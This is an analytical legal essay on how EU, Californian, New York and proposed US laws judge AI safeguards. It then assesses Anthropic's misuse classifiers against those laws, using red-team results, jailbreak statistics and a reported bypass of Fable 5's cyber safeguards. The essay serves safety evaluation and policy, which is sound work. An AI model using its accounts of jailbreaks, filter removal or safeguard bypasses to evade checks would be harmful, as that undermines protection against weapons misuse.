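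The Workado order contains the most useful list of what a company must keep to support a claim about a classifier: the test method and the reasons for it, the data, the mix of categories in the data, the steps taken to keep training and test data apart, the counts of correct and incorrect verdicts, and evidence that contradicts the claim. The order binds only Workado, but another operator with these documents could answer most of the questions in this section.

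Workado must keep most of its records for five years. A European operator may need to keep its records longer, because people can generally bring claims under the new directive for ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Privacy law limits how much user content a company can store for that long, but test results, settings and counts of outcomes usually contain little personal data.

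| Record | What it should show | Where the need for it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Every public claim about performance, with its date | Which test supported the claim, and whether that test used the kind of material customers submit | Workado, NGL |
| Test files | The method, the data, the separation of training and test items, and all four counts of right and wrong verdicts | Workado |
| Outside evaluations | Who designed, paid for and edited them | Evolv |
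| Supplier documents | The supplier's test results, its disclaimers and the operator's own checks | Rite Aid |
| Results by group and location | Whether errors fall more heavily on some people | Rite Aid |
| Versions, thresholds and updates, with dates | What was running when the harm occurred, and why the operator chose that setting | Evolv, directive 2024/2853 |
| Alternatives considered | Why the operator rejected a better tool or left available information unused | Ramirez, American design-defect law |
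| Flags and their outcomes | How many were wrong, who reviewed them and what happened next | Rite Aid, Raine |
| Complaints and unfavourable evidence | When the operator learned of a problem and what it changed | NGL, Workado, Ramirez |

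## What AI safety laws require of safeguards

Negligence, consumer protection and product liability law apply to AI developers much as they apply to other companies. Legislators have also started to write laws specifically for AI, and several of these cover developers' safeguards. The clearest example is a European ban on AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent, because its drafters explained in some detail when an imperfect safeguard is good enough.

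### The EU ban on sexual images without consent

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, prohibits a short list of practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) added two more, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other concerns child sexual abuse material.

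The most obvious targets of the ban are "nudification" apps. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that users need only an email address and an ordinary portrait, and that the first few images are free. A company that offers an app for this purpose breaches the ban, no matter how well its filter catches other misuse.

For most AI developers, the second branch of the ban matters more. It covers a system built for other purposes, such as a general image editor, if it meets two conditions. First, its design, training, capabilities or features make the prohibited images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification". Second, it lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" that outcome and to correct misuse that the provider observes or hears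 about.

"Reliably prevent" on its own would come close to a duty of result. Because "reasonable and adequate" qualifies it, the provider of a general tool has a duty of care, though a demanding one. Recital 12 treats measures as adequate if they keep up with the state of the art and can be shown either to prevent the prohibited images or to "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. A provider therefore has to show both that its safeguards keep up with the best in use and that they work. If the whole industry's filters were poor, matching them would not be enough.

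The recital lists content classifiers and filters among the possible measures, along with cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, restricting usage and detecting abuse. It gives no recall figure for any of them, and the word "sufficiently" is open to interpretation. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them as the articles do.

### What "reproducible" does to a single failure

Suppose an image editor receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of which ask for prohibited images, and its filter has 99% recall. Ten prohibited images get through every day, and under a duty of result each one would be a breach.

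Under the ban, a provider's liability may depend on how the ten failures came about. They are hard to call reproducible if each came from a different request and none of those requests works again when repeated, but they are plainly reproducible if all ten came from one phrasing that gets past the filter every time. Recall is 99% in both cases, so a provider that measures only recall can't tell which case it is in.

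A provider can test whether a failure is reproducible by rerunning the request that caused it. If a user reports a prohibited image and the same request produces one in 30 of 100 reruns, the failure is reproducible. If none of the reruns produces one, the rule of three suggests a success rate below about 3%. But image generators are partly random, and even at a 2% success rate, a user who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of getting at least one prohibited image. The regulation does not define "reproducible", so it is unclear whether such a failure counts. It probably should if the app allows that many attempts, since needing more attempts does not reduce the harm to the person pictured.

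It is also unclear whether the outcome has to be reproducible with the safeguards on or off. If they are off, almost any capable image model could produce these images repeatedly, and the case would depend entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable and adequate. If they are on, a provider whose filter left only scattered failures would not be in breach, because the outcome would not be reproducible. A cautious provider should assume that the test applies with safeguards off. On either reading, a single image does not by itself put a provider in breach.

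That leniency ends once the provider knows about a weakness. The safeguards must also correct "observed or reported misuse", which under recital 12 includes ways of getting around them. If the provider has done nothing about reports that users are sharing a phrase that defeats the filter, the filter's overall recall will be a poor defence.

Developers who let people download their models are in a harder position because they can't update copies that others already have. The recital accounts for this by requiring only corrective measures that are reasonable given how the developer released the system. The meaning of "significant technical modification" also matters. Retraining a model to undo its refusals probably qualifies. Deleting a separate filter from the downloaded code might take a one-line change, and a developer that relied on such a filter could get little credit for it.

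The ban does little to discourage overblocking. Recital 12 leaves several kinds of nudity outside the prohibition, including medical images, some non-realistic art and pictures of people who have consented. A classifier can detect a naked body but can't determine whether the person agreed to the picture, just as a copyright filter can't determine whether a clip is a parody. The simplest way for a general image editor to comply is therefore to refuse all realistic nudity of anyone who might be real, which the ban doesn't penalise. In recital 14, the legislators say they tailored the prohibition closely enough to respect freedom of expression.

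Testing creates a further difficulty because a provider may have to try to generate child abuse material to find out whether its model can produce it. Recital 13 mentions compliance testing as a legitimate use, but only where national law provides a "without right" defence, so a provider should check that law before testing begins.

### Grok and the first days of enforcement

The ban followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) reports that Grok gained picture-editing features in late December 2025, and that an "avalanche" of sexualised fakes of women and girls followed on X. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, users made the fakes from ordinary photos posted online, and the people shown included politicians and, reportedly, minors.

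A ban limited to tools built for nudification would have missed Grok. The second branch fits it well, because so many users got similar results that nobody could have called them flukes. But many of the pictures that caused the outcry showed women in bikinis or underwear, and recital 12 excludes realistic images of adults that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity. A filter could therefore meet the new standard and still let such pictures through.

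National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office enforce the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the bans apply are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the higher of the two maximum fines applies to large companies and the lower to small ones. A nudification startup with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €140,000, which may not deter it much.

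NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban took effect. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop such apps from spreading through their services. This is not evidence about classifiers, because these sites exist to make the prohibited images. The problem is how to enforce the ban against operators who are often outside Europe.

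### Accuracy duties for high-risk systems

Article 15 of the AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. This category includes facial recognition of the kind Rite Aid used and software that monitors exams for cheating. A chatbot's content filter or a hospital's de-identification program would usually fall outside it.

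The word "appropriate" in Article 15 makes this a duty of care. The article also says systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which is stricter if taken literally, but a court would probably read that phrase together with the rest of the article.

Providers must also state their system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. Under Article 9, they must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance, and must judge the residual risk acceptable. The Act therefore requires thresholds but lets providers choose them. Suppose exam software has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, and ten of 500 students cheat. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags about ten other students. A university can work this out from the instructions before it buys the software, but the Act does not settle whether it is acceptable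 for about half of the flagged students to be innocent.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The regulation that introduced the nudification ban postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including exams and facial recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Its drafters cited delays, including late technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to comply with the law, so the standards may eventually define "appropriate" more precisely.

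Under recital 39, a provider that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the postponed deadline can keep selling that type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change triggers the full duties. Classifiers tend to get worse as the world around them changes, so the rule gives some providers a reason not to update systems that need it.

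Companies that generate text, images, audio or video already have a duty concerning technical reliability. They must mark the output as artificial in a form that machines can detect. Jarovsky quotes the standard, which requires the marking to be effective and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", considering costs and the state of the art. The Ninth Circuit similarly demanded "everything feasible" of Napster, but it did not expressly allow for cost.

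### The most capable models and the Code of Practice

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act applies to any provider that offers models in the EU, wherever the provider is established (Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so it covers the large American and Chinese developers.

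Under Article 55, these developers must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model adequately against theft and intrusion. Article 55 does not require developers to eliminate the risks or specify how much risk may remain after mitigation.

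The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is much more detailed. Independent experts drafted the code with the Commission's backing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The code requires signatories to analyse four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer has to define measurable tiers for each risk, based at least on what the model can do, and explain when the risk would be acceptable. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. Otherwise, it has to add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model.

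The code requires safeguards to be appropriate and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". One example it gives of such pressure is jailbreaking, which means wording requests to get around a model's restrictions. Its example of a safeguard is filtering inputs and outputs. Developers have to test whether a safeguard works as planned, whether people can get around it, and whether it is likely to become less effective.

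Suppose a developer decides that its model's risk is acceptable if the filter stops at least 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon. In a test on 500 such requests, the filter stops 480, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 97%, so the true figure could be below the developer's limit. A developer that took the safety margin seriously would not count this as a pass. But the code lets each company set its own limit, so another developer could choose 90% and pass easily with the same filter. The Commission can object to a limit that seems too loose.

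The code is also voluntary. Developers that follow it can use it to show that they meet their duties. However, recital 41 of the 2026 regulation describes such codes as having "limited legal effect", without the presumption of compliance that an official standard gives. A developer that doesn't sign must satisfy Article 55 another way.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it identifies catastrophic risks, mitigates them and uses outside parties to assess how well the mitigations work. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,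 or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon.

SB 53 requires a company to explain its mitigations and then do what it promised, but it does not require the mitigations to be effective or even reasonable. This works like a duty of result on terms the company writes itself. A developer that promises not to release a model until its filter blocks 99% of test attacks breaks the law if it releases the model at 98%, while a developer that promises "appropriate safeguards" may well comply even if it releases a model at 80%.

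The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, though two other provisions limit this. Developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, so outsiders can compare them. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

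Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They do not normally have to report a dangerous answer that gets past a filter unless serious harm follows, so the state will not learn about earlier misses that might have served as warnings.

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have used this substantive duty of care to decide whether a particular filter was good enough. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to SB 53.

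The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislation had changed in a similar way. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and its successor, SB 53, requires transparency instead.

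### Bills in Congress

Three Senate bills from autumn 2025 would treat safeguards in different ways. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Developers that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Unlike SB 53, the bill would give the government first-hand test results. As introduced, it sets no standard that models must meet in testing and leaves Congress to decide on one later.

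The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would let people sue AI developers under federal product liability rules, including for failing to take reasonable care in a system's design. The Act would settle whether software counts as a product for these claims, but courts would still have to decide case by case whether a filter's miss rate was reasonable.

The GUARD Act, also from Hawley and Blumenthal, would keep minors away from AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance). It would require age checks to use commercially reasonable methods that reliably and accurately determine whether a user is an adult. Of the three, this comes closest to a reliability standard for a classifier, but as with Ofcom's "highly effective", nobody can tell from the text whether a check that admits 2% of 17-year-olds meets the standard.

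Neither the laws in force nor these three bills set a maximum error rate for a safeguard.

| Law | What it requires of safeguards | Kind of duty | Who sets any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU nudification ban, general tools | "Reasonable and adequate" measures to "reliably prevent" the images | Care, with evidence that the measures work | Nobody, though measures must match the state of the art |
| AI Act, Article 15, from December 2027 | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Care | The provider, which must publish it |
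| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | Mitigation of systemic risks, robust to attack under the code | Care | The developer, which must justify its limits |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's published framework promises | Result, on the developer's own terms | The developer, if it chooses to |

### Whether the law should set a number

The EU legislators defend the flexible wording mainly as a matter of proportionality. In recital 14, they justify the ban's interference with free expression and business partly by noting that providers of general tools need to take only reasonable and adequate measures. A requirement of 99.9% recall might have led some of those providers to withdraw lawful products.

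In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) favour defining how much risk society should accept, but advise companies not to base release decisions directly on risk estimates yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. They suggest using limits on acceptable risk to help set thresholds for a model's capabilities, which are easier to test. The Code of Practice takes much the same approach.

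The usual counterexample is aviation, where regulators expect a catastrophic failure of a large aircraft's systems to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Proving this directly would take billions of test hours, so engineers calculate it from the known failure rates of many separate parts. That works because no one is trying to make the parts fail. But people who attack a filter study it and look for new ways past it, so a failure rate measured against last month's attacks may not hold next month.

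This is a good reason not to write a single figure into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no figures at all, because a regulator could require a certain result against a current set of attacks and update the set regularly. China's published pass marks for chatbots show that a government can do something similar, whether or not those particular numbers are right.

Supporters of licensing want an official to approve a model before its release. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) argued that governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models, and that developers should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, but in 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's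 lead in AI.

A licence would change who bears the burden of proof. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model, and the attorney general then has to find any broken promise. An applicant for a licence would have to produce test results before release, and weak evidence would count against it. But the licensing agency would still have to decide how many misses to allow. If it didn't publish that limit, developers would have to infer it from the applications it refused.

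In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose stricter liability over prohibited images for the app stores, payment providers and web hosts that support AI tools. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. The sites were actively hosting manipulated images of eight members. For many of the others, the search found traces such as old index entries or links to nudification tools. The proposed liability is modelled on Britain's existing "failure to prevent" offences, under which a company is liable if someone associated with it commits bribery or fraud for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had adequate or reasonable procedures to stop them.

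Like the Austrian order in *UPC Telekabel*, that requires an outcome, allows a defence of reasonable effort, and puts the burden of proof on the company. It would suit classifiers fairly well. An app store that missed one nudification app among thousands could defend itself with its test results, but only if it had measured how often its classifier missed such apps.

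## Testing an AI developer's misuse filter against those laws

None of those laws sets an error rate for a misuse filter, the software meant to stop an AI model from helping someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. A regulator or court judging such a filter would want to know how well comparable filters work. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and measured its own products.

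### From training data to suspended accounts

Before training a model, a developer can run a classifier over the training data and remove dangerous material. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists classification among the company's methods for cleaning training data. Removal has limits, because researchers need much of the same biology to develop vaccines and medicines.

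Once the model is in use, classifiers screen users' prompts and the model's answers. They can check an answer as the model writes it and stop it partway through. Some newer systems use a single classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together.

Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so developers run a simpler check first. In Anthropic's 2026 design, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the model already computes as it writes. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system blocks an exchange if their combined score is too high. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation discarded most of the irrelevant material. The probe can raise many false alarms because each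 one only sends the exchange to the larger classifier. But the probe also limits the system's recall, since the larger classifier can't catch harmful exchanges that the probe doesn't pass on.

A blocked user may get a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Fable passes flagged requests to a less capable Claude model. Developers can also search past conversations for patterns of misuse and suspend the accounts responsible. For its Astra model, OpenAI described refusal training, protections against misuse, and monitoring that can stop unauthorised activity. It also planned to limit who could use Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. Anthropic similarly limits access to Mythos, which is the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

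### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) wrote a list of permitted and restricted content, which they called a constitution. They used a language model to generate examples of both kinds and trained classifiers on those examples. They then invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

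The prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the researchers built a more practical version aimed at chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing apply to the prototype, not to this version.

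One attack on the prototype appeared to succeed because of an engineering fault. The classifier correctly flagged a harmful answer, but the service then sent up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words). A court would probably treat this as a failure of the safeguard even though the classifier made no mistake, so developers need to test the whole service.

### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had people attack four designs using eight dangerous questions. They recorded a high-risk weakness whenever a single attack method got more than five of the questions answered at least half as fully as an unprotected model would answer them.

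| Design | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

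Testers have found ways past every one of these designs. They found the fewest weaknesses per attempt in the design with the probe, but that rate is based on a single weakness. If the design were no better than the one above it in the table, testers would still have found at most one weakness about half the time. If it were no better than the oldest design, the chance would be about 12%. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards partway through. The evidence that the new design uses less compute is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to defeat.

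The number of weaknesses per attempt is also not a miss rate, because someone who has found a method can use it again. The closest figure to a miss rate comes from about 7,000 saved exchanges by testers whose attacks were not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe alone, and fewer succeeded against the probe and a larger classifier together. People who can adapt their attacks to the new filter would presumably succeed more often.

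To measure refusals, the researchers ran the final design on a month of real traffic. It flagged 0.05%, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the updated version of the old design in the table refused only 0.073%, and the drop from that is just under a third. These figures are shares of all traffic, not false positive rates, but the two are nearly the same if seriously harmful requests are rare. Anthropic says the final design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run one of its larger models.

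### Figures for newer models

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted many false positives because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the overblocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August the company retrained the classifier and cut the number of biology requests going to a weaker model by about 85%.

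That percentage alone isn't enough to calculate the remaining false positive rate. An 85% cut would leave 6% if the filter had been diverting 40% of harmless biology questions, and 13.5% if it had been diverting 90%. A regulator would also need to know how the miss rate changed. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on dangerous and dual-use research, but "generally" could mean recall of 90% or 99.9%.

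On the cybersecurity tests in Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Fable 5 scored about the same as the weaker model that takes over its flagged requests, which suggests that the filter caught most of the test tasks. But ordinary capability tests don't include attempts to evade a filter. The September card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

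A better system can also reduce both errors at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. A trade-off between the two errors that was reasonable for an older model may therefore be hard to defend once a better model exists.

Government evaluators have tested some of these filters, but their published conclusions are less precise. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for attacking versions of their system. Anthropic says CAISI considers Fable 5's cyber safeguards extremely strong. This outside assessment is useful support, but a court couldn't use it to calculate how many dangerous requests get through.

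### A billion exchanges a month

A hypothetical developer's model handles a billion exchanges a month, of which 100 are seriously harmful. Its filter has a 5% miss rate, close to the 2025 result, and a 0.1% false positive rate. It catches 95 of the harmful exchanges and misses 5. It also wrongly flags about a million others, so roughly one flag in 10,500 is correct.

At a minute each, checking every flag would occupy about 100 full-time reviewers, who would spend nearly all their time reading innocent people's conversations. Looking only at accounts with several flags would help a great deal more if false alarms were random, but some innocent users, such as virologists, regularly ask questions that look suspicious. With 100 million users sending ten messages each, only about a dozen innocent users would get three wrong flags in a month if errors were random. The developer would need some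 way to recognise users like virologists before it suspended anyone.

The developer also can't observe the five misses. It would have to read a random sample of about 600 million unflagged exchanges to expect to find three of them. Its 5% miss rate must therefore come from test attacks, and its figure of 100 harmful exchanges is an estimate too. In a dispute, the other side could challenge both numbers.

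A **duty of result** would require that the model never give seriously harmful help, and the developer would breach it about five times a month. Raising recall to 99.9% would still leave about one miss a year. The developer could comply only by disabling the model for whole subjects, much as Anthropic nearly did with biology, and it would still need a classifier to recognise those subjects.

The conclusion changes if the law forbids attacks rather than dangerous answers. Most people who receive a dangerous answer will presumably never carry out an attack. Nobody knows the real rate, even roughly, but if one miss in 10,000 contributed to an attack, 60 misses a year would lead to one about every 170 years. Defining the forbidden result as an attack would therefore help the developer's record more than any likely improvement in its software, but the law would not apply until people had been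 hurt.

Under **a duty of reasonable care**, the five misses don't settle whether the developer complied, and the comparison with other filters matters. A 5% miss rate compares reasonably well with the 4.4% from 2025, although the two figures come from different tests. The false positive rate is harder to defend, since Cunningham and colleagues published a design in January 2026 that flagged half as much traffic and required little computation. A large developer would need a good explanation for never having tried anything similar.

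The developer should also be able to explain why it chose its threshold. Suppose a lower one would catch 98 of the 100 harmful exchanges but produce two million wrong flags. If each wrong flag costs a user ten cents' worth of time, the change costs an extra $100,000 a month and prevents three misses. By Hand's formula, the developer should make the change if the average miss does more than about $33,000 of damage. The average would be that high if one miss in 30,000 led to a billion-dollar catastrophe. The developer can't prove that the true average is lower, so it would be wise either to lower the threshold or to show that another safeguard catches the same three exchanges.

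The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defends a cautious threshold from the user's point of view. He argues that if a filter sends 5% of someone's requests to a weaker model, the practical alternative was to use the weaker model for everything. This is a good answer to complaints about overblocking, but not to someone harmed by misuse the filter missed, because keeping the stronger model private would have prevented that miss.

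I think the developer in this example would probably satisfy a duty of care if it had chosen its threshold for good reasons, tested the filter against capable attackers and fixed weaknesses quickly. The 95% figure alone would not be enough.

**A documentation duty** like the one in California's SB 53 holds the developer to its own published framework. Five misses a month, or even 50, would not by themselves violate that duty unless the developer had promised fewer in its framework.

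Useful records would show how the developer defined "seriously harmful", where its estimate of 100 came from, how it chose the test attacks and what happened after the filter flagged something. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework that covers both the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. Such a document can prove that a company has a procedure, but an outsider still needs the test results to judge whether the filter works.

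### Eighteen days of export controls

The United States government restricted Fable 5 through export controls, not through any of these three duties. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cyber safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities, including one working demonstration of an attack. On 12 June the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

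Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) notes that the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, an outcome that *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes as a "fragile truce".

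The 99% is recall against one known attack method that the developer had just trained its classifier on, so it doesn't measure the filter's recall against new attacks.

The episode also shows that a developer who takes reasonable care, and so has a good defence to a negligence claim, can still lose access to its market within three days of release. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, whether or not its maker was careless. Napster was in a similar position once Judge Patel could keep it offline.

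### Where the comparison with privacy and content law holds

Privacy and content cases help show how to measure a misuse filter, but they offer little guidance on how many misses to allow. The arithmetic is the same, though the effect of a low base rate is even more extreme here than in child abuse detection. Layers also work the same way. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other, which helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked better. The records that the FTC required of Workado would be equally useful to an AI developer.

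A 75% recall target from document review has no bearing on a filter for biological weapons, just as nobody would use a court's view of smoke alarms to set the miss rate for medical tests, even though the same arithmetic applies to both. This doesn't weaken the case for borrowing the methods, such as testing on local data and checking a sample of what the filter let through.

Content law also suggests a remedy for overblocking, which is to let users request access. Adults in American libraries can ask a librarian to unblock a page, and Anthropic's verification programmes let some professionals apply for looser safeguards. Justice Kennedy's concern about delay applies to both, since a vaccine researcher who waits three months for approval is hardly better off than one who is refused. Unlike library patrons, the researcher has no constitutional claim, because Anthropic is a private company.

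### Determined adversaries

The most common objection to the analogy is that some people deliberately try to defeat a misuse filter, whereas nobody disguises patients' names to avoid detection. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes, and a state can make far more attempts than an ordinary user.

Safeguards under privacy and content law also face adversaries. Researchers trained software to find the names that a hospital's program had missed, and people alter illegal images to defeat hash matching. In *UPC Telekabel*, the Court of Justice accepted that some customers would get around a block and asked whether the block seriously discouraged them. That standard suits misuse filters well, because testers can measure how much effort a bypass takes.

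In the test of Anthropic's final design, the one high-risk weakness took 30 hours to find. That would deter someone who was merely curious, but it would be a small obstacle for a group prepared to spend a year building a weapon. A law that requires an "effective" filter should therefore specify which attackers the filter must work against.

### Harm from a single miss

An average miss rate is a poor summary of a misuse filter's risk because nearly all the expected harm may come from a handful of requests. A missed request about a pathogen could, in the worst case, contribute to thousands of deaths, whereas a missed name usually harms one patient and a missed song costs a record company some sales.

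Sharma and colleagues argue that a person without expertise would need detailed, reliable answers to most of their questions to build a weapon. If someone needs eight answers and each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of getting all eight on the first try is about one in 25 billion. But a universal jailbreak removes that protection, because a method that works on one question works on most of the others too. This is why the researchers counted methods that got answers to several questions, and a regulator should ask for that count as well as the miss rate per exchange.

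The reply is also weaker for skilled attackers, who may be missing only one step. In its June card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

In principle, catastrophes need no new kind of duty, because a duty of care already becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. But this approach has the same weakness as Hand's formula for rare catastrophes, and here the developer that estimates their probability also profits from releasing the model.

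### No agreed test set

Researchers have compared de-identification programs on the same hospital notes since 2006. AI developers mostly write their own dangerous test questions and grade the answers themselves, so one company's 5% error rate can't be compared with another's 2%. Publishing a common set of questions would give attackers a list of useful ones and let developers train their filters to pass the test.

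As with child abuse images, a public body could hold the material in secret and run each company's filter against it. CAISI's tests of Fable 5 before and after the change show that a government can at least get access to the filters.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are also drafting a common way to grade jailbreaks. The current proposal scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. This should help a government decide whether a jailbreak justifies shutting down a model. It won't show how often jailbreaks occur, and it would be used to judge the companies that are drafting it.

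### No way to take an answer back

An AI developer can't recover dangerous instructions from someone who has read them. By contrast, a litigant who hands over a privileged email by mistake can often demand it back and keep it out of the trial, and a platform can restore a post it wrongly removed.

A developer can still act after its filter misses a request for help building a weapon, because building one takes time. If it finds the exchange in its logs, it could suspend the account, alert the authorities and retrain the filter to block the same request from other people. These steps depend on someone noticing the miss, and a developer can't take them when people have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers.

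The objection works against the comparison with document review, but not against every comparison with privacy law, because a hospital that posts patient notes online can't take back a name either. An AI developer that relies on privacy law to defend its miss rate should therefore expect a regulator, however useful the model is, to point out that Expert Determination allows only a "very small" risk.
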